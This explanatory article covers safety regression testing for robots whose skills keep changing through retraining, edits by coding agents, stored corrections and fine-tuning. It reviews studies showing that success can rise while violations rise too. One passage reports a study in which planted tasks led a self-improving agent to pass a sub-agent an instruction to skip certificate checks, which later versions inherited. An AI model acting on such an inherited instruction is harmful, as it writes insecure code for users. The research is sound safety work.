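# Safety regression testing for robots that keep learning new skills

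## Robot skill libraries and regression testing

Many robots now work from a library of skills, such as grasping a cup, opening a drawer or driving up to a table, and the library keeps changing after the robot enters service. Engineers retrain one skill, a language model rewrites another, or the robot stores a person's correction for later use. Safety regression testing checks after each change that the robot still follows the safety rules it followed before and still recovers when something goes wrong. The idea comes from software, where developers rerun old tests after every edit. Most studies of it in robots date from 2026, and most of their trials ran in simulators.

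### What a skill is

A robot arm receives motor commands many times a second, and a planner that had to choose each one would never get as far as the task. A skill packs a stretch of those commands into one unit that the planner can call. The usual definition comes from the options framework, which Sutton and colleagues published in 1999. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an option as a triple,

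$$o = (I_o, \pi_o, \beta_o)$$

where $I_o$ is the set of states in which the skill may start, $\pi_o$ is the policy that picks actions while the skill runs, and $\beta_o(s)$ is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the skill stops in state $s$. For a grasp skill, $I_o$ might hold the states in which the object is within reach and the gripper is empty. The policy moves the hand and closes the fingers. A simple stop rule sets $\beta_o$ to 1 once the fingers stop moving, and to 0 until then.

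The definition does not require a skill to be learned. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that the policy can be a hand-written controller, a motion planner or a network trained on demonstrations. It adds that stopping does not prove a skill had its intended effect. A gripper's fingers may have stopped because they closed on air, so a tester has to look at the object to know whether the grasp worked.

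A skill library, as described in *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019), is a collection of skills that the robot can reuse across tasks. The planner, which may be a fixed program, a search algorithm or a language model, chooses among them. A composition is a sequence of skills that completes a task. In *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026), each skill stops when the robot reaches a subgoal, such as a particular grasp pose, and the next skill starts from whatever state the last one left behind. If an update makes the grasp skill hold mugs by the rim instead of the handle, the pouring skill will start from new states even though nobody has changed it.

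The stop condition is easy to leave out. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of omitting it, using a simulated system that switched among four trained modules on a step counter. Among episodes (single runs of a task) that reached the goal arrangement, the rotating modules still held it at the end in 2.3%, compared with 73.4% for one policy trained on the same total budget. Restoring the stop condition raised the figure in every repetition of the training. The comparison rests on four repetitions per setup, but the two sets of results did not overlap.

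### Four kinds of update

The incumbent is the version of a skill now in use, and the candidate is the version that may replace it. How much an engineer can learn by comparing the two depends on what kind of thing has changed.

Sometimes the candidate is a program that a language model has written or edited, so an engineer can read exactly which lines of code changed. The change is often small. *ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 774 revisions that a coding agent made to manipulation programs, and the median revision changed three functions, about 0.5% of the program. Even a short, readable change can affect other tasks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot programs written by coding agents, describes a case from a system named DynaHarness. A revision extended a routine for putting things into a microwave to every other fixture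 in the kitchen. It passed a side-by-side comparison with the incumbent, but in the next full evaluation there were 79 fewer successes across five test conditions that involved placing an object on a stove. Reverting the revision restored those successes.

Retraining a skill's neural network, by contrast, replaces its weights, which are long lists of numbers from which no engineer can read off a change in behaviour. Qin and colleagues write that a retrained skill "carries no changelog". If every skill has its own network, the engineer at least knows where the change is, because retraining the grasp network doesn't alter the drawer network's parameters. The drawer skill may still behave differently inside a composition, for the reason given above.

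A stored correction does not immediately change any existing skill. It becomes an entry in a memory, and in some later task the robot's software retrieves the entry and a language model reads it before writing code or choosing an action. Li and colleagues describe two such systems: DROC, which stores knowledge distilled from people's corrections, and LYRA, which stores Python skills that a person has accepted. An engineer can read every entry in full but cannot tell from an entry when the software will retrieve it. Retrieval matters a good deal, since LYRA succeeded in 93% of cases when it retrieved relevant entries and in 66% when its developers filled the prompt with entries drawn at random.

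Fine-tuning shared weights is the kind of change whose effects are hardest to trace. Several skills may run on one network, commonly a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. Training that network to pour better also changes weights used for grasping and wiping, and an engineer cannot identify any skill as unaffected by comparing the old and new weights. Robo-COP, another system in the survey, fine-tunes a shared model on pieces of its own past runs. It adopts the new weights only after checks show no loss of task success or of previously admitted skills, so the checks must cover more skills as the library grows.

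### One update followed through ASPIRE

*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA and four American universities, describes a system that uses program updates and stored corrections together. A coding agent writes, runs and debugs robot programs using a fixed set of functions for perception, planning and control. In one example, a simulated household robot has to drive to a radio on a table and pick it up.

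The first program failed because the robot located the radio but repeatedly failed to reach it. ASPIRE's execution engine had recorded the inputs, outputs, and return status of every function call, along with images from just before and after it. This trace showed that perception had returned a position for the radio, but each navigation call had returned a planning error. The program had set the robot's target position within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the margin that the planner keeps clear to avoid collisions.

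The agent left perception and grasping unchanged and wrote a routine that tries several positions around the radio and uses one that clears the margin. With this routine, the robot completed the pick-up. ASPIRE then stored the lesson as "Multi-Angle Approach". The entry describes how to recognize the failure, when to apply the repair and how the repair works, and some entries also include a sketch of code. Lu and colleagues call these entries skills, but in the terms used here they are closer to corrections, because an agent working on another task reads the entry and writes a program based on it rather than running the entry itself.

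A proposed entry must pass two checks before it joins the library. First, a fresh agent, which did not find the repair, receives the entry and attempts the original task on some of the starting conditions. A coordinating agent then confirms that the program used only permitted functions, and it admits the entry only if the fresh agent reproduced the success. The rule on permitted functions is mainly meant to prevent cheating. According to Li and colleagues, it forbids calls that expose the simulator's hidden state. Neither check covers how the robot behaved while completing the task. The repair in the radio case respected the collision margin, but if the available functions had allowed a repair that shrank the margin, the fresh agent might have reproduced the success just as well.

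With Claude Opus 4.6 as the coding agent, ASPIRE averaged 72% task success on three suites of LIBERO-Pro, a simulated tabletop benchmark that moves the objects or changes the instruction. CaP-Agent0, an earlier coding agent, averaged 18%. On the radio task, ASPIRE reached 88%, against 56%. A later revision of the paper adds newer models, and with Claude Opus 5.5 the average over 80 LIBERO-Pro tasks is 99%. The library also improved success on ten long tasks, each tested in two altered forms with no further debugging. The success rate was 4.7% with an empty library and 30.5% with one built from 90 earlier tasks.

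The team has much less evidence from a real robot. They gave a coding agent on a physical two-armed robot three lessons from simulation and ran 20 trials per condition. Successes rose from 13 to 19 for lifting a can and from 0 to 11 for working a drawer, and stayed at 20 for placing a bowl.

Some tasks got worse as the library grew. Under a changed instruction, turning on a stove and placing a moka pot succeeded in 68% of trials with lessons from 50 tasks, but in only 26% with lessons from 90. Lu and colleagues say that old entries may turn stale or misleading, since ASPIRE checks each one only when it is added. But a drop on one task may be due as much to which program the model happened to write as to the library. When Lu and colleagues ran the debugging process three times from an empty library, the program for opening a middle drawer scored 0%, 100% and 0%, while the average over ten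 tasks stayed between 59% and 67%.

The ASPIRE paper reports success rates, tokens, cost and time, but doesn't count collisions, excessive forces or any other violations (events in which the robot breaks a rule it must keep while working), before or after an update. It lists safety monitoring among the things that real-world use still requires. The paper is therefore good evidence that a robot's library can improve quickly under automatic checks, but it provides no evidence on whether the robot stays as safe during that improvement.

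### Regression testing, and what changes with a robot

In ordinary software, a regression is something that used to work but stops working after an edit. Developers guard against regressions by keeping their tests. For example, a test for a function that converts joint angles into a gripper position feeds it known angles and compares the result with the correct position. If the test passed yesterday and fails today, the edit is the likely cause, and the developer can read it to find out why. The tests usually come with the code and take few resources to run, so a developer or a coding agent can run them after every change. A large project may rerun only the tests that an edit could affect, and may block or withdraw a release when one fails.

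Robot researchers have copied parts of this. Lifelong Robot Library Learning, a 2024 system that Li and colleagues discuss, replays earlier tasks after it reorganises its library. If a task that used to succeed now fails, the system puts the earlier working example back into memory. This is a true regression test, but it checks only whether tasks succeed.

Regression testing carries over imperfectly from software because software practice assumes a component that engineers can specify, test on a fixed input, and compare line by line with its predecessor. Qin and colleagues observe that a retrained policy does not meet this assumption. Its behaviour is statistical. A grasp that works four times in five will pass most single tests and fail the rest, even if the skill has not changed, so the tester has to compare success rates over many episodes. Results also vary between training runs. In the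 same simulated study, one method's best success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% depending on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. Repeating a test does not always provide more evidence, because a deterministic simulator with the same seeds and stored memory reproduces the old episode.

Software developers compare versions of a program to predict what a change might break and to find the cause when something does break. Testers can do neither with retrained weights, because the weights are unreadable, so they learn about the change only from the robot's behaviour. Skills written as programs can still be compared this way, but their outcomes also vary with object positions, friction and sensor noise.

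Unlike a failed software test, a failed robot test can break the gripper, the object, or something nearby, and reverting the code does not repair the damage. The survey cites an evaluation in which a frontier model drove an arm's end effector directly, and the researchers halted the real-robot trials after unsafe actions damaged hardware. Testing in simulation avoids that risk but is less accurate. The programs that Sun and colleagues developed for eight real tasks succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in rebuilt simulated scenes and in 62 of 80 on the robot. Worse mismatches occur. Li and colleagues describe a controller for robotic endoscopy that looked sound when researchers replayed recorded data but completed none of 16 physical insertions, each of which ended in an emergency stop. The problem is most serious for safety tests, because they are meant to detect behaviour that nobody wants to provoke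 on real hardware.

An invented example, with made-up numbers, puts the problem in its simplest form. A robot arm in a warehouse has a grasp skill, and its engineers retrain it. The incumbent succeeds in 80% of episodes and the candidate in 88%. Episodes with at least one violation, such as squeezing harder than a force limit allows, rise from 1% to 2%. Counting one episode per task:

| Per 1,000 tasks (invented) | Incumbent | Candidate | Change |
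| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful episodes | 800 | 880 | +80 |
| Episodes with a violation | 10 | 20 | +10 |

The rows overlap because an arm can squeeze too hard and still deliver the object. A regression test that measures only success would pass the candidate. A test that also counts violations would show that they had doubled, if it ran enough episodes to detect such rare events. The engineers would then have to decide whether 80 more deliveries are worth 10 more episodes with a violation, which depends on whether the excess force dents a cardboard box or squeezes somebody's hand.

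## Why a robot can succeed more often and become less safe

In the warehouse example, retraining increased both successes and violations. An update can cause this in at least five ways, several of which may occur at once. Researchers have measured some of these effects on robots, mostly simulated ones. They have inferred others from how the systems work, or observed them only in software agents.

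### Choosing updates by success alone

Suppose engineers train several candidates for a skill that puts plates in a rack, and some move faster or grip harder than others. A faster arm finishes within the time limit more often and a harder grip drops fewer plates, so both raise the success rate. If the promotion gate (the test a candidate must pass before it replaces the current version) counts only successes, the engineers will keep the fast, forceful version even though they weren't trying to select for speed or force. The next round of training starts from that version and may make it even faster and more forceful.

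A robot can succeed more often while becoming less safe only if its unsafe behaviour doesn't make the task fail, which depends partly on how the simulator treats collisions. In tests of navigation from written directions, simulators commonly let an agent slide along an obstacle after hitting it, so a collision barely hinders it. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham (2026) tested five simulated agents, with and without a guard against collisions, under this sliding rule and under a blocking rule, where a collision stops forward movement. Under the sliding rule, the guard left the success rate unchanged, although the share of collision-free successes rose by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points. Under the blocking rule, the guard raised the success rate by 6.9 to 29.3 points and cut the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98%. An engineer comparing only success rates would therefore have seen the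 guard's benefit only under the blocking rule.

Simulated robot arms can also break a rule and still finish the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) describes one successful run in which the contact force exceeds its limit and drops back within a single control step. In another, the arm knocks aside an object unrelated to the task, and the object stays displaced until the episode ends. A check of only the final goal would count both runs as successes.

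On a real robot, a person or a learned detector usually has to judge whether an episode succeeded, and detectors make mistakes. Li and colleagues cite the FailBench benchmark, on which the best of 13 detectors reached a balanced accuracy (a measure that weights each kind of outcome equally) of 0.77. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, explains that if a detector passes a failed contact as a success, the contact enters the training data and the retrained robot may reproduce it. In a simulated system called SEAR, one run saved a success check that later passed 699 attempts, 91% of which had failed. That run ended with a task success rate of 4.6%, while two sibling runs without the check reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

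Even a person's help can reinforce the wrong action. If a grasp starts to slip and the operator takes over and completes the lift, a learning rule that credits the whole episode for the success will make the robot more likely to repeat the grasp that slipped. Luo and colleagues describe TORL-VLA, a system that addresses this on real robots by withholding credit from the robot's actions before the takeover.

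### Caution that training overwrites

A robot may have learned to slow down when somebody reaches into its workspace, although only a few of its demonstrations contain such a moment. Whether it still slows down after learning new tasks depends on what the later training data contain. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, write the ideal training loss after task $k$ as an average over every task so far, which in slightly simplified notation is

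$$L_k(\theta) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{n=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D_n}\left[\ell\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o, T_n),\, a\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $D_n$ for the demonstrations of task $T_n$, and $\ell$ for the error in predicting the demonstrated action $a$ from the observation $o$. In practice, the earlier demonstrations are no longer fully available, so most of the terms for earlier tasks drop out. The weights that made the arm slow down can then change without raising the loss the engineers see.

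Engineers usually guard against this with experience replay, which mixes some stored episodes from earlier tasks into the new training. The store can be small. Hong and colleagues limited theirs to 20% of the number of demonstrations used for one task, divided equally among all earlier tasks. If each task had 100 demonstrations (an assumed figure), the store would hold five episodes from each of the first four tasks during training on the fifth. If the arm slowed for a person in two of a task's 100 demonstrations, a random sample of five would miss both about 90% of the time.

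There is good evidence that forgetting is often milder than this suggests. Luo and colleagues cite simulated tests in which vision-language-action models with broad pretraining forgot far less than small policies trained from scratch. Simple replay sometimes eliminated forgetting, and skills that seemed lost came back quickly with further fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues tested real robot arms using replay and a fixed scale for the robot's actions. Scores on earlier tasks changed by an average of only 0.1 points out of 100 over four sequences of five tasks. But these tests score whole tasks, such as stacking bowls, so a robot could keep its score and still lose the habit of slowing down for a person.

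### Skills that hand over in a new state

When a retrained grasp takes mugs by the rim, as in the earlier example, the pouring skill may break more rules although nobody has touched it. The chance of a violation while pouring is

$$V = \sum_s p(s)\,v(s)$$

where $p(s)$ is the probability that the grasp skill ends in state $s$, and $v(s)$ is the probability that the pouring skill breaks a rule when it starts from $s$. Retraining the grasp changes $p$ and leaves $v$ alone.

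Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pouring skill spills on somebody in 1% of episodes when the hand holds the mug's handle and in 20% when it holds the rim. If the incumbent grasp takes the rim in 5% of episodes and the candidate takes it in 40%, switching to the candidate raises the rate of these safety violations from 1.95% to 8.6%. A test of the grasp alone might favour the candidate, because a rim grasp may hold the mug very securely. A test of the pouring skill from its usual starting states would give the same result as before.

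The 20% is an assumption, but we have reason to expect trouble from unfamiliar starting states. A policy trained by imitation learns only from the situations in its demonstrations. Luo and colleagues explain that a small error can move the gripper to a position the demonstrations didn't cover. The policy has learned no suitable response there, so its next error may be larger.

The survey also gives a hypothetical example of how damage could pass through several steps when a robot practises by itself. The robot crushes an object while exploring. A revised reset routine, which should return the scene to a usable starting state, then leaves the object where the gripper cannot reach it. If the outcome detector misses the damage, the robot may keep the episode as useful experience. The survey also cites a simulated study in which changes kept passing their tests during 123 rounds of automatic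 skill discovery, yet the target task never succeeded, partly because learning had concentrated on the first step of long skill sequences. The failure in that study was a loss of task success, but passing component tests could hide a loss of safety in the same way.

### Corrections applied in the wrong place

A stored correction that suits one task may be wrong for the next. Suppose a kitchen robot drops a heavy glass, and its owner tells it to grip glasses more firmly. A week later it cracks a thin one, and someone else tells it to grip them more gently. Each correction suits the glass that prompted it, but the robot's grip on a third glass may depend on which correction the software retrieves or, if it retrieves both, which one the language model follows. The microwave repair described earlier is a real example of a repair applied too widely, although the evaluation counted task failures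 rather than unsafe actions.

A correction can also stop working because the robot has changed. Luo and colleagues give the example of a new gripper, which may make a stored force threshold wrong while the broader advice to release, back away and grasp again remains sound. They argue that each stored change should come with a record of the conditions it depends on, including the inputs it needs, the meaning of its actions and the physical range in which it worked. A single date or confidence score for the whole memory would not show which condition no longer held. They add that no one has yet developed a general rule for detecting when a once-valid record has become outdated.

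The clearest experiment on a harmful stored instruction used software agents. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent edits both a second agent and its own procedure for making improvements. The experimenters planted benchmark tasks that used self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. The first agent responded by giving the second a standing instruction to skip the certificate check that protects web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks outside the benchmark. They kept doing so after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

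A robot could reuse a bad repair from its memory in the same way, since an entry that made one task succeed may not be restricted to that task. The attack relied on planted tasks, so it cannot show how often this would happen without them. Pu and colleagues cite other work for the claim that even benign fine-tuning or accumulated experience can weaken an AI system's safety. But a software agent's failure to refuse a dangerous request is a different measure from a robot arm's collision rate, and it would be a mistake to assume that the effects are the same size in robots.

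### Safeguards whose assumptions have changed

A shield checks each action that a robot proposes and changes or blocks those that break a constraint. It works only while the numbers it checks mean what they meant when the engineers set its limits, and an update can change their meaning without touching the shield. A good example is action normalisation, which rescales commands of different sizes so that most of them lie between −1 and 1 for the network. Hong and colleagues use the formula

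$$\tilde a = 2\,\frac{a - q_{0.01}}{q_{0.99} - q_{0.01} + \epsilon} - 1$$

where $a$ is the physical command, such as the angle a joint should turn in one step. The values $q_{0.01}$ and $q_{0.99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that command in a reference data set, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the robot runs, the network outputs $\tilde a$ and the software converts it back:

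$$a = q_{0.01} + \frac{\tilde a + 1}{2}\,(q_{0.99} - q_{0.01} + \epsilon)$$

So the physical movement depends on both the network and the percentiles. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a joint's percentiles are −0.05 and 0.05 radians per step, and that a shield blocks any network output above 0.8. Ignoring $\epsilon$, that limit corresponds to 0.04 radians. The engineers then add a task with larger movements and recompute the percentiles as −0.10 and 0.10. An output of 0.8 now turns the joint by 0.08 radians, and the shield still allows it. A shield that checked the command after its conversion to radians would still work, but a learned monitor trained on normalised actions might not.

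Hong and colleagues measured how recomputing the percentiles affects task performance. On a real two-armed robot, they fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$, a pretrained vision-language-action model, through four sequences of five tasks. Each score came from ten trials. When they recomputed the percentiles at each stage, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 22.7 points, and by between 13.1 and 36.4 points in the individual sequences. Their remedy was to set the percentiles once, from eight calibration runs recorded before any of the tasks. With this fixed scale, the average change was only 0.1 points.

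The shift in scale can be large. In one of the robot's action dimensions, the calibration runs covered a range 34.7 times as wide as the first task's demonstrations, so the same change in the network's output would produce a movement 34.7 times as large with the calibration percentiles as with the demonstration percentiles. Luo and colleagues infer that a limit stated in the old coordinates would need rechecking. This follows directly from the formula, but the experiment did not test any safety limit.

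Their survey extends the argument to other parts of a self-improving robot. The table condenses their list, which they based on analysis, not accident counts. A world model (second row) is a learned predictor of what will happen after an action.

| What the update changes | Assumption that may fail | What a recheck may still miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy or state estimator | The controller's limits, delays and uncertainty estimates still hold | Hidden contact, or outdated uncertainty estimates |
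| World model or its training data | Predicted contacts and failure rates match reality | Rare damage |
| Reward, judge or selection rule | A high score means intended, safe behaviour | Gaps in the scoring rules, or shared sensor errors |
| Memory, skills, runtime or reset routine | Starting conditions fit, and the robot can recover from the end state | Damage that a rollback cannot undo |
| Training or research code | Access limits, separate tests and budgets still hold | Permitted experiments with hazards that nobody modelled |

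### A stronger grip and a missing check

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the step-counter experiment described earlier, describes a hypothetical case in which choosing the skill that succeeds more often also breaks a safeguard. A new version of a grasp skill succeeds more often than the current one, but it closes the gripper with 40% more force and skips an optional check that the hand is aligned with the object.

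The robot's run-time guard software checks each action separately. If, for illustration, the incumbent used 10 newtons and the hard limit were 20, the candidate would use 14, which the guard would allow. It would also let the candidate skip the alignment check, because no rule required one, so every action would pass.

The incidence of anomalies still rises, from 0.05 to 0.18. Anomalies are irregularities in the execution record and need not be violations. The system also becomes harder to recover, because the candidate removed the alignment check, which was the only precondition the rollback procedure relied on. Without it, the software might, for example, try to return to the incumbent while the fingers are half closed around a tilted object. The grasp skill's own success rate does not reveal this problem.

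Qin and colleagues propose catching this by comparing the two versions before activation. They summarise each version's recorded runs in six numbers, for success, time taken, retries, violations, anomalies and recovery, and measure how far the two sets differ. They treat a candidate as suspicious if its success improves while the safety-related numbers get sharply worse. In their simulated experiments, the threshold for a rise in the anomaly rate was 0.05, so the grip-force candidate's rise of 0.13 would be well over it. A smaller rise could pass, and one faulty candidate in their experiments passed the first checks with a rise of 0.04 before a later stage caught it.

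Staying below the hard limit makes a force acceptable only if the engineers set that limit for every object and person the gripper might touch. A limit chosen to protect the gripper would still allow it to crush a paper cup. The missing alignment check is harder to defend, because the system depended on it even though no rule required it.

All the figures in the case are hypothetical. Qin and colleagues report that six of the 24 faulty candidates in one simulated experiment followed the same pattern, in which each action complied with the rules but the candidate as a whole was incompatible with the system. They made those candidates faulty on purpose, so the fraction does not measure how often ordinary retraining produces such a candidate.

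### What fine-tuning does to measured safety

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of fine-tuning without planted faults. The researchers built pairs of simulated tasks that require similar movements but differ in whether the robot should do them. In one pair, the safe instruction is to put a power bank on a tray, and the dangerous one is to put it on a stovetop. They fine-tuned four vision-language-action models on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, with no dangerous instructions in the data, and compared early and final versions from the same training runs.

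As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. By the end of training, $\pi_0$, an earlier model in the same family as $\pi_{0.5}$, completed an average of 36% of safe episodes and 33% of dangerous ones. Counting only completed hazards understates the problem, because a robot may do almost everything needed to cause harm and then drop the object. Chen and colleagues therefore also recorded whether the robot reached a critical position, in which harm was imminent. $\pi_0$ reached one in 61% of dangerous episodes.

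They repeated the comparison on a real Franka Panda arm, using harmless stand-ins and a soft mannequin in place of a baby, with 100 trials for each instruction. After fine-tuning on safe tasks only, $\pi_0$ completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. When handing an object to the mannequin, it succeeded in 89% of safe trials and 82% of dangerous ones.

The early versions could do little of either kind of task, so a simpler explanation than lost caution is that the robot gained the motor skill to carry out instructions it had never learned to refuse. Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on actions may also suppress or bypass knowledge of danger from the models' vision-language training. They point out that a vision-language model used to judge the scenes recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in their test. But it was a separate model, so its answers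 are weak evidence about what the robots' own models had learned.

The same experiments show that fine-tuning can also make the robot safer. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations of refusal, one for every demonstration of a safe task, in which the arm starts towards the objects but returns to a safe resting position before the critical point. On the real arm, completion of dangerous tasks fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks went from 46.0% to 47.4%. Safe success varied by task, rising from 37% to 55% for discarding a cigarette and falling from 42% to 35% for discarding valuables. In simulation, the remaining dangerous completions clustered where the safe and dangerous versions of a task were hard to tell apart. Refusal training worked well on hazards that the data taught the arm to recognise, but how the arm would respond to a new kind of hazard remains unknown.

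### When success and safety improve together

Other results suggest that more capable robots are not always less safe. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) compared several vision-language-action models in simulation and found that the better-performing ones tended to have fewer successes that involved a safety violation, although all the baseline models remained unsafe. The study compared different models, so it does not show how one model's safety changes over a series of updates.

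This result may still be compatible with that of Chen and colleagues. A clumsy arm that knocks into things breaks collision rules and often fails its task too, so better control helps with both. If the rule is to refuse a task, better control lets the arm complete more of what it should have refused. Whether an update makes a robot more or less safe may therefore depend on the kind of constraint, and a single safety score that mixes the two kinds could stay level while compliance with one improves and compliance with the other gets worse.

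Some training methods include safety constraints in the learning problem. Luo and colleagues describe constrained policy optimisation, which keeps each step of policy search close to satisfying the constraints. They also describe Recovery RL, which learns to estimate the chance of a violation and hands control to a learned recovery policy when that chance crosses a threshold. Its developers tested it in simulation and on a surgical robot. SafeVLA, which Chen and colleagues cite, applies constrained learning to vision-language-action models. These methods address the problem of choosing by success alone, but only for constraints that somebody has written down.

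Runtime safeguards can also improve safety without lowering the success rate. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer that changes each proposed action only as much as needed to satisfy collision constraints. With movement limited to translation, the layer raised the collision avoidance rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 18.7% to 77.9%, and *VLSA* also reports better task execution. *SafeLoop* (2026) wraps a model in software that backs the arm out of risky situations. Averaged over 24 simulated tasks, it cut hazards involving the robot's body from 22.9% to 5.7% with one model, while success went from 67.7% to 68.2%. In a separate comparison, another method had slightly fewer body hazards than *SafeLoop* (4.4% against 5.2%) but more hazards involving objects (9.9% against 6.8%), so which method is safer depends on which hazards the tester counts.

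These safeguards act while the robot is running and are not evidence of how training changes a model. They also depend on assumptions about the underlying model that an engineer would have to check again after retraining it.

Much less is known about safety over a long series of updates. Hong and colleagues followed real arms through five tasks in a row but scored only task performance. Chen and colleagues counted dangerous completions on a real arm, but only after a single stage of fine-tuning. Qin and colleagues compared checked and unchecked releases over six rounds of upgrades, but in simulation and with planted faults. None of these studies tracks naturally occurring safety loss on a real robot over many updates. In their literature survey, Luo and colleagues similarly report that none of the studies they compare on how improvements break down follows interacting failures over a long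 deployment.

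## Turning safety rules into tests and counting unsafe actions

To track a robot's safety across updates, engineers need checks that a computer can apply the same way to every version. Safety rules usually start as sentences, such as "keep out of the charging area" or "never squeeze a person's hand". To turn a sentence into a test, engineers must choose which signal to read, where to set the limit and what to count when the robot crosses it. A mistake in any of these choices can make an unsafe robot look safe. In one published case, a safety layer got a nearly perfect score by stopping the robot.

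### Rules about a single moment

A predicate is a statement that is either true or false of the robot's current state $s$ and proposed action $a$. Three common constraints look like this:

$$\phi_{\text{zone}}:\ p(s)\notin Z \qquad \phi_{\text{speed}}:\ \lVert v(s,a)\rVert \le v_{\max} \qquad \phi_{\text{force}}:\ f(s)\le f_{\max}$$

Here $p$ is the gripper's position, $Z$ is the forbidden zone, $v$ is the gripper's velocity and $f$ is the contact force. A shield can test a commanded speed before the robot moves, but there is no contact force to measure until the gripper touches something, so a force rule needs either a prediction beforehand or a sensor reading afterwards.

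A safety check may not measure what its name suggests. In the simulated system used for the step-counter experiment, Qin and colleagues found that a check labelled as a force limit did not measure contact force. It multiplied the size of the commanded movement by 15 and compared the result with a limit of 20 newtons. An earlier check capped the movement at 1.5, so the product could never exceed 22.5. The check was therefore a second speed limit, and it would have passed a gripper that pressed hard while barely moving.

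Limits should come from a source other than the robot under test, because limits based on an unsafe robot's behaviour would be too loose. *SafeVLA-Bench* takes its 200-newton contact limit from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. It also limits joint torque to 87 newton-metres, the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees and the movement of an uninvolved object to 5 millimetres. These limits are proxies for use in a simulator, and meeting them does not certify a real robot as safe. Some limits don't suit every task. For example, a robot has to tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack, so the benchmark drops the tilt limit for that task. If a task combines the wine rack with another activity, the benchmark drops the tilt limit for the whole episode and may miss an earlier spill.

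Predicates can also test whether a skill succeeded. *META-Robot* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores predicates such as "contact detected" with each skill and evaluates them before and after every call. Engineers could store safety limits in the same way, but checking only before and after a grasp would miss a force that spiked halfway through.

### Rules about a whole run

A robot moving at 0.6 metres per second cannot stop the instant somebody walks up to it, so a workable rule might give it two time steps to slow to 0.25. Signal temporal logic is a notation for rules like this. It combines comparisons on measured signals with operators such as $\mathbf{G}$, "always", and $\mathbf{F}$, "at some point within a stated time":

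$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{person near} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,2]}\,(v \le 0.25)\big)$$

Each comparison has a margin, here $0.25 - v$, which is positive when the robot is within the limit. The rule's robustness value, written $\rho$, combines the margins. "Always" takes the smallest one, because a single bad moment breaks the rule. "At some point" takes the largest, because a single good moment is enough. Here are two invented runs in which a person is near from step 1 onwards:

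| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person near | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Run A, speed | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Run A, margin | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Run B, speed | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Run B, margin | −0.35 | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Step 0 doesn't matter because nobody is near. In run A, the best margin from step 1 to step 3 is +0.05, and the later steps give the same value, so $\rho = 0.05$ and the robot followed the rule. In run B, the best margin over the same steps is −0.05, so $\rho = -0.05$. The robot braked slightly too late and missed the limit by 0.05 metres per second.

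A robot that slowed down on every third step and sped up in between would satisfy the formula, so the engineer should instead require the robot to stay slow while the person is near. Running a few deliberately bad traces through any new formula can reveal mistakes like this.

*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a related logic whose basic statements are either true or false. Its ten rule templates draw on a US workplace-safety manual and a US food code. One template requires a grasp to stay stable from pick-up to release. Software compiles each template into a small state machine that follows the run step by step. An ordinary state machine for this task stays in its "violated" state after the first violation, so it cannot count a second one or measure how long the first lasted. *SafeManip* resets the machine once the robot has recovered, so a tester can distinguish a candidate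 that violates a rule five times in an episode from an incumbent that violates it once.

### Rules that need judgement

A computer can measure the distance in a rule such as "Do not put a knife down near a child", but a person or program must also recognise the knife and the child and decide whether the child could reach the knife. Engineers can reduce this judgement by labelling objects in advance. Huang and colleagues labelled 262 kinds of objects and fixtures with properties such as "fragile" or "microwavable", so that one rule covers everything with that property. These labels are always available in a simulator, but a real robot has to recognise objects through its cameras. Labels also don't determine whether a child behind a glass door is "near" the knife.

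For such rules, a vision-language model can judge images from each run, but its mistakes then become part of the count. If $r$ is the true share of episodes with a violation, $h$ is the share of violations that the model detects, and $q$ is the share of safe episodes that it wrongly flags, the measured share is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = h\,r + q\,(1-r)$$

As an invented example, suppose a judge flags 90% of unsafe episodes ($h = 0.9$) and 5% of safe ones ($q = 0.05$). If the incumbent's true unsafe rate is 1%, the judge flags 5.85% of its episodes, and most of those are false alarms. If the candidate's true rate is 2%, the judge flags 6.7%, so the measured rate rises by only about a seventh when the true rate doubles. If the candidate is instead exactly as safe as the incumbent but moves in a way that raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the judge flags 6.84%, which is higher than the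 rate for the candidate that is twice as dangerous.

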